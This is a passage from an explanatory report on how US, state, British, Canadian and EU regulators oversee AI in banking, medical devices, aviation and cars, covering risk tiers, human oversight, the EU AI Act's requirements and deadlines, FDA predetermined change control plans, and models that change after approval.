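These steps protect the bank better than they protect its applicants. The agencies define model risk by its adverse financial consequences, and their examples are losses, errors in financial reports and poor decisions. If the model wrongly gives a reliable borrower a 9% chance of default, the bank rejects her and never learns that she would have repaid, so outcomes analysis cannot detect the mistake. Fair-lending law separately forbids discrimination, but a model can reject reliable borrowers without discriminating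 against any protected group.

### Generative AI and the lack of penalties

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". This boundary may be hard to draw. If a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and passes an income figure to the credit model, the guidance covers the credit model but not the language model that supplied one of its most important inputs. Part of the bank's validation could still catch errors in that figure, because input quality affects a model's inherent risk.

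An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to work out the risks of agentic AI themselves. It cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The percentage is large partly because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021, and the figure is not specific to banks.

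The agencies' statement that non-compliance with SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism" follows from rules they adopted in 2021, so in its last years SR 11-7 had no more legal force than SR 26-2 has. An examiner could not criticise the bank in the example for failing to follow SR 26-2, but could object that it was unsafe to lend $2 billion a year using a model that the bank knew underestimated defaults.

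### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026, when it issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, announced in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC took the name from a recent executive order and uses it for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", not for machines that surpass people. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, because the principles of SR 26-2 already apply to other AI. The OCC drafted the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

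The framework does not bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It may still influence what banks do. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework shows banks what examiners may consider. Banks therefore have a good reason to prepare answers to the likely questions.

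The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six pillars. The last column of the table applies each pillar to a hypothetical AI agent that refunds disputed card payments of up to $200.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which accounts can it reach, and what must it never do? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How much harm could a wrong refund do, and can the bank reverse it? |
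| Control | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Could a customer's message trick it into paying? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which executive is responsible, and who sees the errors? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | How quickly can staff switch it off, and who handles refunds then? |
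| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence shows that the controls still work? |

Human controls and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars.

The OCC suggests assigning each use of AI to a risk tier based on its potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives the software, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Under SR 26-2, by contrast, complexity raises a model's inherent risk, and software that follows fixed rules does not count as a model. The OCC's approach is closer to the FDA's two risk axes and EASA's limits on AI, which also combine the severity of a failure with the system's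 independence.

The OCC distinguishes between a person in the loop, who approves an output before it takes effect, and a person on the loop, who watches the system and can intervene. According to Morrison Foerster, a person on the loop needs the practical ability to intervene as well as the authority. Suppose the refund agent handles 50,000 disputes a month. An employee who had to approve every refund, working eight hours a day for 20 days, would have about 12 seconds for each, which is too little for a meaningful review. The bank might do better to hold all refunds for an hour and have the employee investigate unusual patterns. That would also help with rare failures, which the OCC wants monitoring to catch alongside changes in average performance. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time would still make about 50 errors a month, and all of them could be payments to the same group of fraudsters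 in one afternoon.

The first component comes close to an alignment requirement because it covers a system's purpose, permitted scope and means of correction. Before deploying a system, a bank may document its intended and excluded uses, the data it can access, the actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. But the OCC says only that a bank "may" do this, and documenting limits does not show that the system will stay within them. To show that, the bank would need the testing in the sixth pillar.

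The framework is for the OCC's examiners, not the Federal Reserve's or the FDIC's. In April, the three agencies said they would issue a joint request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, particularly generative and agentic AI. It is unclear whether they have. *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026), published by the payments news site PYMNTS in mid-September, still described a federal gap, and Newsroom America's account of the November framework does not mention the request.

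In *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026), Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes report that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have questioned banks about their use of advanced AI models. According to their sources, the questions include whether a bank uses Chinese technology and whether it can control increasingly autonomous systems.

### The state examiners' playbook

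State regulators published their own guide for examiners seven weeks before the OCC did. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), their national organisation, released it on 16 September 2026 for use at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the guide contains questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and tiers of risk. Unlike SR 26-2, the guide covers generative AI.

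State agencies supervise 79% of US banks, according to CSBS. They supervise a much smaller share of the industry's assets, because the largest banks have national charters. Most state-chartered banks are far below the $30 billion level at which SR 26-2 becomes most relevant, so the playbook may be more useful to them. It also applies to companies that federal bank examiners mostly do not visit, such as independent mortgage lenders and money transmitters. If one of these companies used the credit model from the example, a state examiner might be the only supervisor to ask how the company had tested the model.

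The states appear to be using the playbook. In *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026), PYMNTS reports that they are making AI part of routine supervision and telling companies more clearly how they are expected to document their use of it.

### British and Canadian rules

Britain and Canada have kept generative AI within their model risk rules. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 since May 2024 to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The statement defines models to include methods with qualitative output, so it can cover a system that writes text, whereas SR 26-2 covers only numerical estimates. Each bank must also make a named senior manager responsible for its model risk framework.

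Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published a revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027, and an older version for deposit-taking institutions remains in force until then. The revised guideline explicitly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model, and it applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks.

Both regulators expect firms to meet the principles in their documents and can press firms to close any gaps, though neither document is a statute. A Canadian bank that used the refund agent would have to decide whether the agent was a model, rate its risk and review it accordingly. A US national bank could voluntarily follow much the same process under the OCC's framework.

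### How well banks comply

Little public evidence shows how well US banks follow model risk guidance, because examination findings are confidential. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) says that banks "typically comply closely" with documents like the OCC's framework, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible, since a bank deals with the same examiners year after year and has little to gain from straining the relationship.

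A bank can have an approval process and still approve a bad model, as happened in the best-known failure. In January 2012, nine months after the agencies issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase's investment office adopted a new model to estimate how much its trades might lose in a day. The new model roughly halved the estimate, which brought the office back under its risk limit. According to the bank's inquiry, staff ran the model through hand-updated spreadsheets, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, as its developer had intended. This made the trades look safer than they were. The bank's reviewers knew about the manual spreadsheets but approved the model under pressure from the investment office to work quickly. The trades lost more than $6 billion. In 2013, the OCC ordered JPMorgan to improve its management of model risk, among other things, and the bank paid about $920 million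 in penalties to US and British regulators.

In a review that ended in 2021, the European Central Bank carried out 200 inspections of internal models at 65 large banks and found more than 5,000 shortcomings. As a result, the risk-weighted assets that these models calculated, which determine how much capital a bank needs, rose by about 12%. Most of the models were not AI, and banks have an unusually strong incentive to underestimate risk in such models. Still, the review suggests that outside inspectors find many faults that a bank's own validators have missed or tolerated.

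### The dispute over the federal approach

Federal regulators defend their approach as a better use of effort. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, told the Senate in February 2026 that Washington had too often tried "to eliminate rather than manage risks" since the 2008 financial crisis, according to the OCC's *Comptroller Gould Testifies on Agency Priorities* (2026). Campbell's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI. Lighter oversight makes sense for a tool that summarises meetings, and the OCC's risk tiers follow similar reasoning. But this reasoning is weaker support for excluding all generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2, because the exclusion also covers high-risk uses.

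Federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes a middle position in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), where he argues that examiners already have some tools for making sure these systems operate safely.

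Examiners' ability to oversee AI models with existing tools depends partly on when they may use them. Law360 reports in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to drop recent policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism, warning that they could hinder oversight of AI-related risks. The threshold may matter more than the wording of SR 26-2. Since examiners cannot criticise a bank for ignoring guidance, they have to rely on their power to criticise unsafe practices, and a higher threshold could force them to wait until a weak control has caused serious losses.

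In *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for banks, asks for clear rules on AI. It argues that model risk management can still work if banks and regulators adapt it to continuous model changes and autonomous decisions. It cites the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which it says helped electronic payments grow by settling who was liable when something went wrong. Under that act, a customer who reports a stolen bank card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. A similar rule for payments by AI agents would make banks pay for more of their agents' mistakes, which would give them a reason to test the agents properly even if no examiner asked.

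## What does the EU AI Act add to the sector gates?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds a common list of AI requirements to the sector gates, which otherwise set their own. For medical devices and several other products, the assessor who already examines the product will also have to check its AI against the list. Aviation regulators must take the list into account when they write their own rules. Lenders will mostly assess themselves. The requirements will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028.

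### Which products count as high-risk

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" AI. Under Article 6(1), AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the sector's law requires an outside assessor to examine the product before sale. In Europe this assessor is usually a notified body, often a private company, which a national authority has designated to check products. The chest X-ray software from the earlier example would be high-risk because it is itself a medical device, and EU device law sends most diagnostic software to a notified body.

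*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An energy-saving feature in a ventilator would still count if a fault in it could stop the ventilator. The law firm Paul, Weiss concludes that makers should look at how a system could realistically fail as well as its stated purpose, and consider guardrails against those failures.

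### What makers must prove

The requirements are in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. Five of them bear most directly on alignment.

| Requirement | Evidence the maker needs | Example for the X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | A file, updated throughout the product's life, of risks in intended use and foreseeable misuse, with tests against thresholds fixed in advance | Radiologists may stop reading the images it ranks last |
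| Data governance (Article 10) | Where the data came from, how people labelled them, whether they represent the intended patients, and checks for bias | Did the training images come from similar scanners and patients? |
| Logging (Article 12) | Automatic records that help people trace dangerous situations | When and how it ranked each image |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it safely | Staff can reorder the queue or switch the software off |
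| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Test results, accuracy figures in the instructions, and protection against errors and attacks | How often it misses an urgent case, including on blurred images |

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. However, the maker has to declare its accuracy figures in the instructions, so a European hospital would get performance data that is often missing from the public record of US clearances. Article 10 also uses "validation data" in the machine-learning sense, which the FDA avoids.

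EU device law already requires risk management and software validation, so device makers will find part of the list familiar. The Act adds rules on data, logging and oversight, and covers fundamental rights such as freedom from discrimination. Without data on ethnicity, a maker can't easily tell whether its software works worse for an ethnic minority. The Omnibus lets developers use such sensitive data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

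Article 14 comes closest to requiring evidence that people can correct a system. It also requires makers to account for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The Act is less explicit about scope, and no article specifically requires the maker to prove that the software never acts outside its intended use. If the X-ray software began cancelling appointments, staff could stop it, and the logs might show what it had done. But an assessor would have to raise the question of scope through the risk file, and might not think of it if the maker had not.

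The Act also requires companies that supply AI to device makers to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the makers need to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The FDA's proposed master files for foundation models would give US device makers something similar, but only if the model's developer volunteered.

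Under a separate rule, a start-up that turns somebody else's general chatbot into a high-risk product takes on the legal duties of a provider. The chatbot's original provider must help the start-up with documents and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

### The direct and indirect routes

Annex I of the Act divides product laws into two sections. The Act applies directly to products under Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The maker follows its sector's usual assessment procedure, and any notified body involved checks compliance with the Act's requirements as part of the same assessment.

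Section B covers aviation, cars, ships and railways, among others. AI in these products can still be high-risk, but the Act's requirements apply to makers only through sector rules. For aviation, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components. The maker of a runway-detection system would then follow aviation rules on human oversight instead of applying Article 14 directly.

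Article 108 originally covered airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The Omnibus added others, including air operations and aerodromes. EASA had already designed NPA 2025-07, its proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, so it could later extend them to more areas of aviation.

A duty to take requirements into account is fairly weak. The Commission could consider the logging requirement, decide flight recorders already do enough, and add nothing. The EU set stricter terms when it moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026. The Commission must make sure the machinery rules reflect the Act's requirements, including those on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. These rules must offer a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. Article 108 covers only Section 2 and sets no deadline for new aviation rules.

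### The dispute over medical devices

Medical devices are on the direct route for now. On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed moving them to Section B as part of a wider revision of the device regulations. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the Act's high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission later adopted an act applying them.

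The European Parliament voted for the same change through the Omnibus on 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device Network, but the Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep both sets of requirements. The Council's position prevailed. The Parliament's press release *AI Act* records the final vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, now calls the revision of the device regulations the "critical vehicle" for its concerns. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament is due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Governments may be more receptive this time. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify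 rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a June progress report, notes that several of them support limiting how far the AI Act applies to devices. Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on a text.

Industry's main complaint is duplication. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that manufacturers need legal certainty and an efficient system. However, device makers probably won't need two separate assessments. Team-NB, an association of the notified bodies that assess medical devices, points out that the Act provides for one integrated procedure. A maker can also keep one risk file and one quality system for both laws. It may still have to work with two sets of legal terms and standards, and its assessor may need a second designation.

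The Omnibus contains a narrower remedy for duplication than moving devices to Section B. It requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where makers can rely on equivalent product rules instead of particular AI Act requirements. That would remove overlaps, perhaps in risk management, and keep the rules on data and logging. If devices moved to Section B, all the requirements would stop applying to them directly, including those with no close equivalent in device law.

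Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warns that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful obligations. BEUC's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), a joint letter to the Commission, opposes the change on behalf of groups representing consumers, doctors, pharmacists, hospitals and others. But Team-NB thinks the choice of section makes no difference to what developers must do, because the EU would copy the requirements into device law.

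Team-NB would be right if the EU copied all the requirements in time. A deadline and mandatory content, as in the machinery rules, would answer most of the critics' objection. Without them, medical devices could end up like aviation, where the EU has barely begun to amend the sector's rules.

### Credit scoring

The Act covers some banking AI through Annex III, a list of high-risk uses. Banking is not in Annex I because a loan is not a product that a notified body certifies. The Annex III list includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals but excludes fraud detection. The personal loan model would therefore be high-risk if its bank operated in the EU. A model that scores only companies would not be high-risk, and the agent that refunds disputed card payments does not appear to fit any listed use.

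Whoever develops a credit model, whether a bank or a supplier, assesses it before use, and no outside assessor checks it. The national financial supervisor normally enforces the rules. A bank can meet most of the quality-management duties by following the governance rules already in EU financial law. This resembles US supervision of model risk, except that the EU requirements are binding and a breach can bring a fine.

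The Act also adds protections for loan applicants. Before a lender first uses a credit model, it must assess how the model could affect people's fundamental rights and notify the authority of the results. An applicant rejected because of the model can ask the bank to explain the model's role in the decision, so a reliable borrower wrongly rated as risky could at least learn that the model had counted against her.

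### Dates, standards and assessors

The AI Act is the clearest case so far of lawmakers adding general AI requirements to existing sector gates, because the same binding list covers products as different as toys and heart monitors. But no notified body has yet had to refuse a product for failing to meet these requirements. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for products, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

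| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force, and Article 108 starts to apply |
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on meeting the Act and product law together |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission decisions on which overlapping requirements makers can skip |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for Annex III uses, including credit scoring |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for designation under the Act |
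| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for regulated products |

The missing standards matter because the Act's wording is general. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, a product that meets it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Without a harmonised standard, the maker and its assessor have to work out what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, and two assessors may disagree. Some product laws also let makers skip the outside assessor if they follow harmonised standards. For products with high-risk AI, makers can do this only if they follow standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all of Section 2.

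According to MedDeviceGuide, the first relevant draft standard, prEN 18286, went out for public comment on 30 October 2025, six months after its target date. It covers the maker's quality management, so even when finished it will not specify how accurate or controllable an AI system should be. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that cover both the Act and product law, but sets no deadline for completing them.

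Assessors may be in short supply too. MedTech Dive reports that national authorities had designated 51 notified bodies under the device rules by October 2025. Those that assess AI will eventually also need a designation under the Act for the kinds they assess. The Omnibus has separate codes for systems that process images, generative AI and emerging types such as agentic AI. Europe therefore expects its product assessors to handle technologies that US model risk guidance excludes.

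Team-NB warned in May 2026 that the designation of assessors might not begin until early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate them and then assess the devices, and Team-NB predicts bottlenecks and "a failed implementation". Its members would carry out the assessments, so they know the procedures well, but they also have an interest in getting more time.

The Omnibus lets existing notified bodies assess AI in the meantime if authorities have already checked their independence and competence. Its recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, describe this power as lasting 18 months. On that reading, the power would expire about six months before the product rules start, and a notified body still waiting for designation in August 2028 could not assess AI devices.

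Products on the market by then don't have to meet the new requirements unless their makers significantly change the design. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company that sells its first unit in July 2028 can keep selling identical ones for years. Makers of AI devices therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline.

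## Can the gates handle a model that changes after approval?

The gates handle changes that a maker plans in advance fairly well, but they have no settled way to handle a supplier that changes a model without warning. They have barely been tested on models that learn in use, because makers of medical devices and aircraft keep their models locked. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards.

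The chest X-ray software from the earlier example could change in four ways. Its maker might retrain it every year on newer images, or add a feature such as detecting broken ribs. If the software runs on another company's foundation model, that supplier might replace the model without telling the maker. Or the software might learn in use, adjusting itself whenever a radiologist corrects its ranking. The maker can test a retrained model or a new feature before releasing it, but it cannot test a supplier's update it does not know about, and software that learns in use has no final version to test.

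### The predetermined change control plan

A US device maker needs new permission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model often counts as such a change. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the maker obtain that permission as part of its original application.

The plan's legal basis is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (§ 360e–4 in the U.S. Code), which Congress added in December 2022. The section covers all kinds of device, and a change consistent with an authorised plan needs no new submission. But the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker cannot win authorisation for a weak product by promising to improve it later. Other makers may use only the original version as a predicate, which keeps changes the FDA never reviewed individually from becoming the baseline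 for the next product.

The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for device makers, explains the three parts of a plan. For the X-ray software, they might look like this:

1. The description of modifications states what will change. The maker might plan to retrain the model on new images from the same types of scanner so that it misses fewer urgent cases. It also states whether software or a person will install each update, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes.
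2. The modification protocol states how the maker will carry out and test each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates reach users.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. It compares the device after each change with the original version, and considers how the changes might affect one another.

Before releasing an update, the maker checks that the plan lists the change, that it followed the protocol, and that the update met the pass marks. If so, the maker records the change in its own files and releases the update. Otherwise, it must decide whether the change needs a new submission, which is usually the case.

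The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. The system's plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as accuracy does not fall below a set level. A retrained version that works 20% faster and is equally accurate can go straight to users. A version for use with a different dose of the drug needs a new submission, because the plan does not mention that change.

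Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, explains that a maker whose update fails a test may fix the problem and test again, and must abandon the change only if it cannot resolve the failure. This is reasonable for an ordinary bug, but repeated attempts make it more likely that an unsafe version will pass by chance. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing one test, a maker that tries five such versions on fresh cases has a 23% chance that at least one will pass.

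A plan cannot take a device beyond its intended use, and it can change the approved patients or conditions only in limited ways. It also works poorly for changes that nobody can describe in advance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) gives updates to foundation models and prompts as examples. A maker could perhaps write a plan that allows any later version of its supplier's model that passes a fixed set of tests, but the FDA has not said whether that would be specific enough. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan does not permit unrestricted replacement of a model.

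### UpDoc's plan

The FDA authorised a PCCP when it cleared UpDoc's insulin app. The FDA's decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five:

- default values and clinical definitions, such as the target range for fasting glucose, the highest dose a clinician can set and the symptoms the system recognises
- new insulin products and their dosing ranges
- new dosing features, such as adjusting a dose for the carbohydrates in a meal
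- changes to the interface, including instructions in Spanish or Mandarin
- new ways of entering existing data, such as another brand of glucose monitor

After each change, UpDoc's software must pass all of the company's automated tests. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, and no change may alter "core clinical decision-making". That last condition is hard to reconcile with the third category, since an app that starts counting carbohydrates will calculate some doses differently. The FDA may regard the clinician's treatment plan as the core decision, but the summary does not explain this.

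A 100% pass rate suits the dose calculator but proves less about the conversational part of the app if, as UpDoc says, a language model runs that part. Even if the tests included 300 spoken glucose readings and the app recorded them all correctly, the rule of three implies that it could still get as many as about 1 in 100 wrong. Automated tests also cannot show that a new default is medically sound, so the plan requires clinical experts to review changes.

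The published categories do not include replacing a language model. If UpDoc wanted to replace its model, it would have to decide whether the new one could significantly affect safety. Under the FDA's clearance letter, the app will be legally adulterated and misbranded if a deviation from the plan significantly affects safety and UpDoc does not seek a new clearance. If UpDoc judged the effect insignificant, it would only have to document the change in its own files, and hospitals and the FDA might not hear of it.

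### An update made under a plan

The update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors identify a scarring disease of the lungs, is one of the few published examples of a PCCP in use. The original version used only CT scans. The updated version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the original when those data are missing.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the product's maker, tested the original and updated software on the same 300 patients. The original detected the disease in 41.0% of the 83 patients who had it, and the update detected it in 44.6%, a difference of three people. The original correctly ruled out the disease in 86.6% of the other patients, and the update did so in 88.0%.

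The plan required the maker to show that the update was less than 10 percentage points worse than the original on either measure. This is a wide margin, equal to about eight of the 83 patients, though the actual results would have met a margin of 2 points. The comparison with the original matters because, if each version only had to come within 10 points of the previous one, four updates could in principle remove nearly all of the software's ability to detect the disease.

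### How many devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) studied 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) in 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 radiology devices with plans in 2025. Together that makes 50 in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three. The FDA's records may partly explain the difference, because the agency's database disagreed with the device's own summary for 9 of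 the 34 radiology devices with plans that the review found up to April 2026.

Dabek and colleagues call the low use of these plans a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. One barrier may be that a maker must know its future changes when it applies. Plans are also optional, and a maker that expects few significant changes gains little from one.

The public sees only part of the plans that exist. About 72% of the summaries that Dabek and colleagues examined reported all four elements they looked for, including how the maker would notify users. In the radiology review, no summary described continuous monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. A hospital can therefore often see what a maker may change, but not what would prompt the change.

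### Learning in use

In its guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), the FDA (2024) allowed devices, in principle, to keep learning while in use, and in its webinar it advised makers to set clear boundaries for automatic updates. But an FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. *AEGIS*, a paper that counts authorised devices up to June 2026, still describes marketed devices as generally locked.

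The number of versions is a large part of the difficulty. If the X-ray software adapted separately in 200 hospitals, its maker would soon have 200 versions to test. Showing that each one fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases would take 600,000 test images in total, and the versions would have changed again before the tests ended.

The software could also reinforce its own mistakes. If radiologists spend less time on the images it ranks last, they will miss more tumours in them. The software would then learn from the radiologists' reports that those images were normal and rank similar ones even lower. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems that learn in use to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible.

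### Design changes in aviation

Aviation controls changes more tightly than medicine does. Under both European and US rules, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect airworthiness, and major otherwise. A manufacturer with the right approvals can usually sign off minor changes itself, but most major ones need the authority's approval.

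For conventional software, European guidance generally treats a change to level A or B code as major if a failure could have serious effects. It treats a change to level C code as major only if the developer changes the code deeply. The level C rule is hard to apply to machine learning, which EASA at first intends to accept only up to that level. Retraining can replace every number in a neural network without altering a line of the program, and the guidance does not make clear whether that is a deep change.

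Since EASA's proposed rules exclude learning in flight, every retrained model would have to go through this process. That keeps untested models off aircraft but can delay urgent corrections. Boeing was still working on its new software for the 737 MAX when the second crash happened.

### Software updates in cars

Car regulators have a gate designed around software updates, UN Regulation 156, which took effect in 2021. It applies in the European Union and many other countries but not in the United States. Before an authority approves a type of vehicle, it examines how the manufacturer manages software updates. If the process is sound, the authority issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

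For each update, the manufacturer must identify the affected vehicles, check that the new software is compatible with them, and assess whether it affects safety or any approved system. If the update would change what the authority approved, the manufacturer needs an extension or a new approval. Inspectors can read an identification number from the car to see which approved software it should contain.

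The regulation also covers installation. A car must reject software that does not come from an authorised source. If an update fails halfway, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must prevent installation while driving if it could be dangerous.

A PCCP lists particular changes for one device, whereas certification under Regulation 156 covers a process that the manufacturer can use for any update. The process is more flexible and leaves a clear record of which software is in which car. However, the manufacturer is the first to judge whether an update matters, and the regulation does not specify how to test a retrained neural network. An update could be the right file, correctly installed, and still make a braking system recognise cyclists less reliably.

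### Revalidation in banking

US banks decide for themselves when a changed model needs new validation. The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 says the timing depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. A bank whose fraud model retrains every night cannot have experts review each version. It could instead validate the retraining procedure, set limits on how much the results may change, and call in a reviewer when a change exceeds those limits.

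SR 26-2 does not tell banks to require suppliers to notify them of changes to a purchased model, although a bank can require this in the contract.

European supervisors are stricter about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. A regulation the EU adopted in 2014 required banks to get permission before making material changes to their credit risk models. A change was material if, among other tests, it caused a drop of 15% or more in the risk-weighted value of the loans the model covered. This test protects against banks changing a model so they can hold less capital, but it could miss a change that treats individual borrowers worse and leaves the total the same.

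### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The Act exempts changes to a learning system if the provider defined and documented them in the first assessment. The exemption is similar to a PCCP, but it is already part of a law that covers many sectors.

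*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define these changes. Existing EU device law has no directly equivalent concept, so a maker may have to judge the same update under two tests. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell static models. The reform would add PCCPs to EU device law, but they would help only with changes a maker can anticipate.

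The Act's definition of a substantial modification depends on what changed, and the provider need not have made the change. A supplier's unannounced update could therefore count as a substantial modification of another company's product. That company would then need a new assessment for a change it had not chosen and might not know about.

### A model replaced overnight

Suppose a supplier sells access to a language model that turns speech and documents into data. One customer uses it in an app that records patients' glucose readings and adjusts their insulin. An aircraft maintenance firm uses the model to read component records and work out when parts are due for replacement. A bank uses it to read applicants' bank statements and pass their income to a credit model.

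The supplier replaces the model without telling its customers. The new model scores better on most tests, but it gets a digit wrong in 1 of every 1,000 numbers, an error the old model almost never made.

| | Insulin app | Maintenance tool | Bank's loan system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is likely to notice? | A patient who hears the wrong number read back | An employee who compares the tool's figure with the record | A loan officer or an applicant who checks the income figure |
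| Who must retest? | The app's maker | The maintenance firm, if it relies on the tool without a full check | The bank, under its own policy |
| Who may stop it? | The maker, the clinic or the FDA | The firm or the aviation authority | The bank, or its supervisor if the practice is unsafe |

If the app takes 10,000 readings a day, the new model will get about ten of them wrong. It might record 118 as 178, which could lead the app to raise a dose that should stay the same. Reading the number back to the patient will catch some of these errors.

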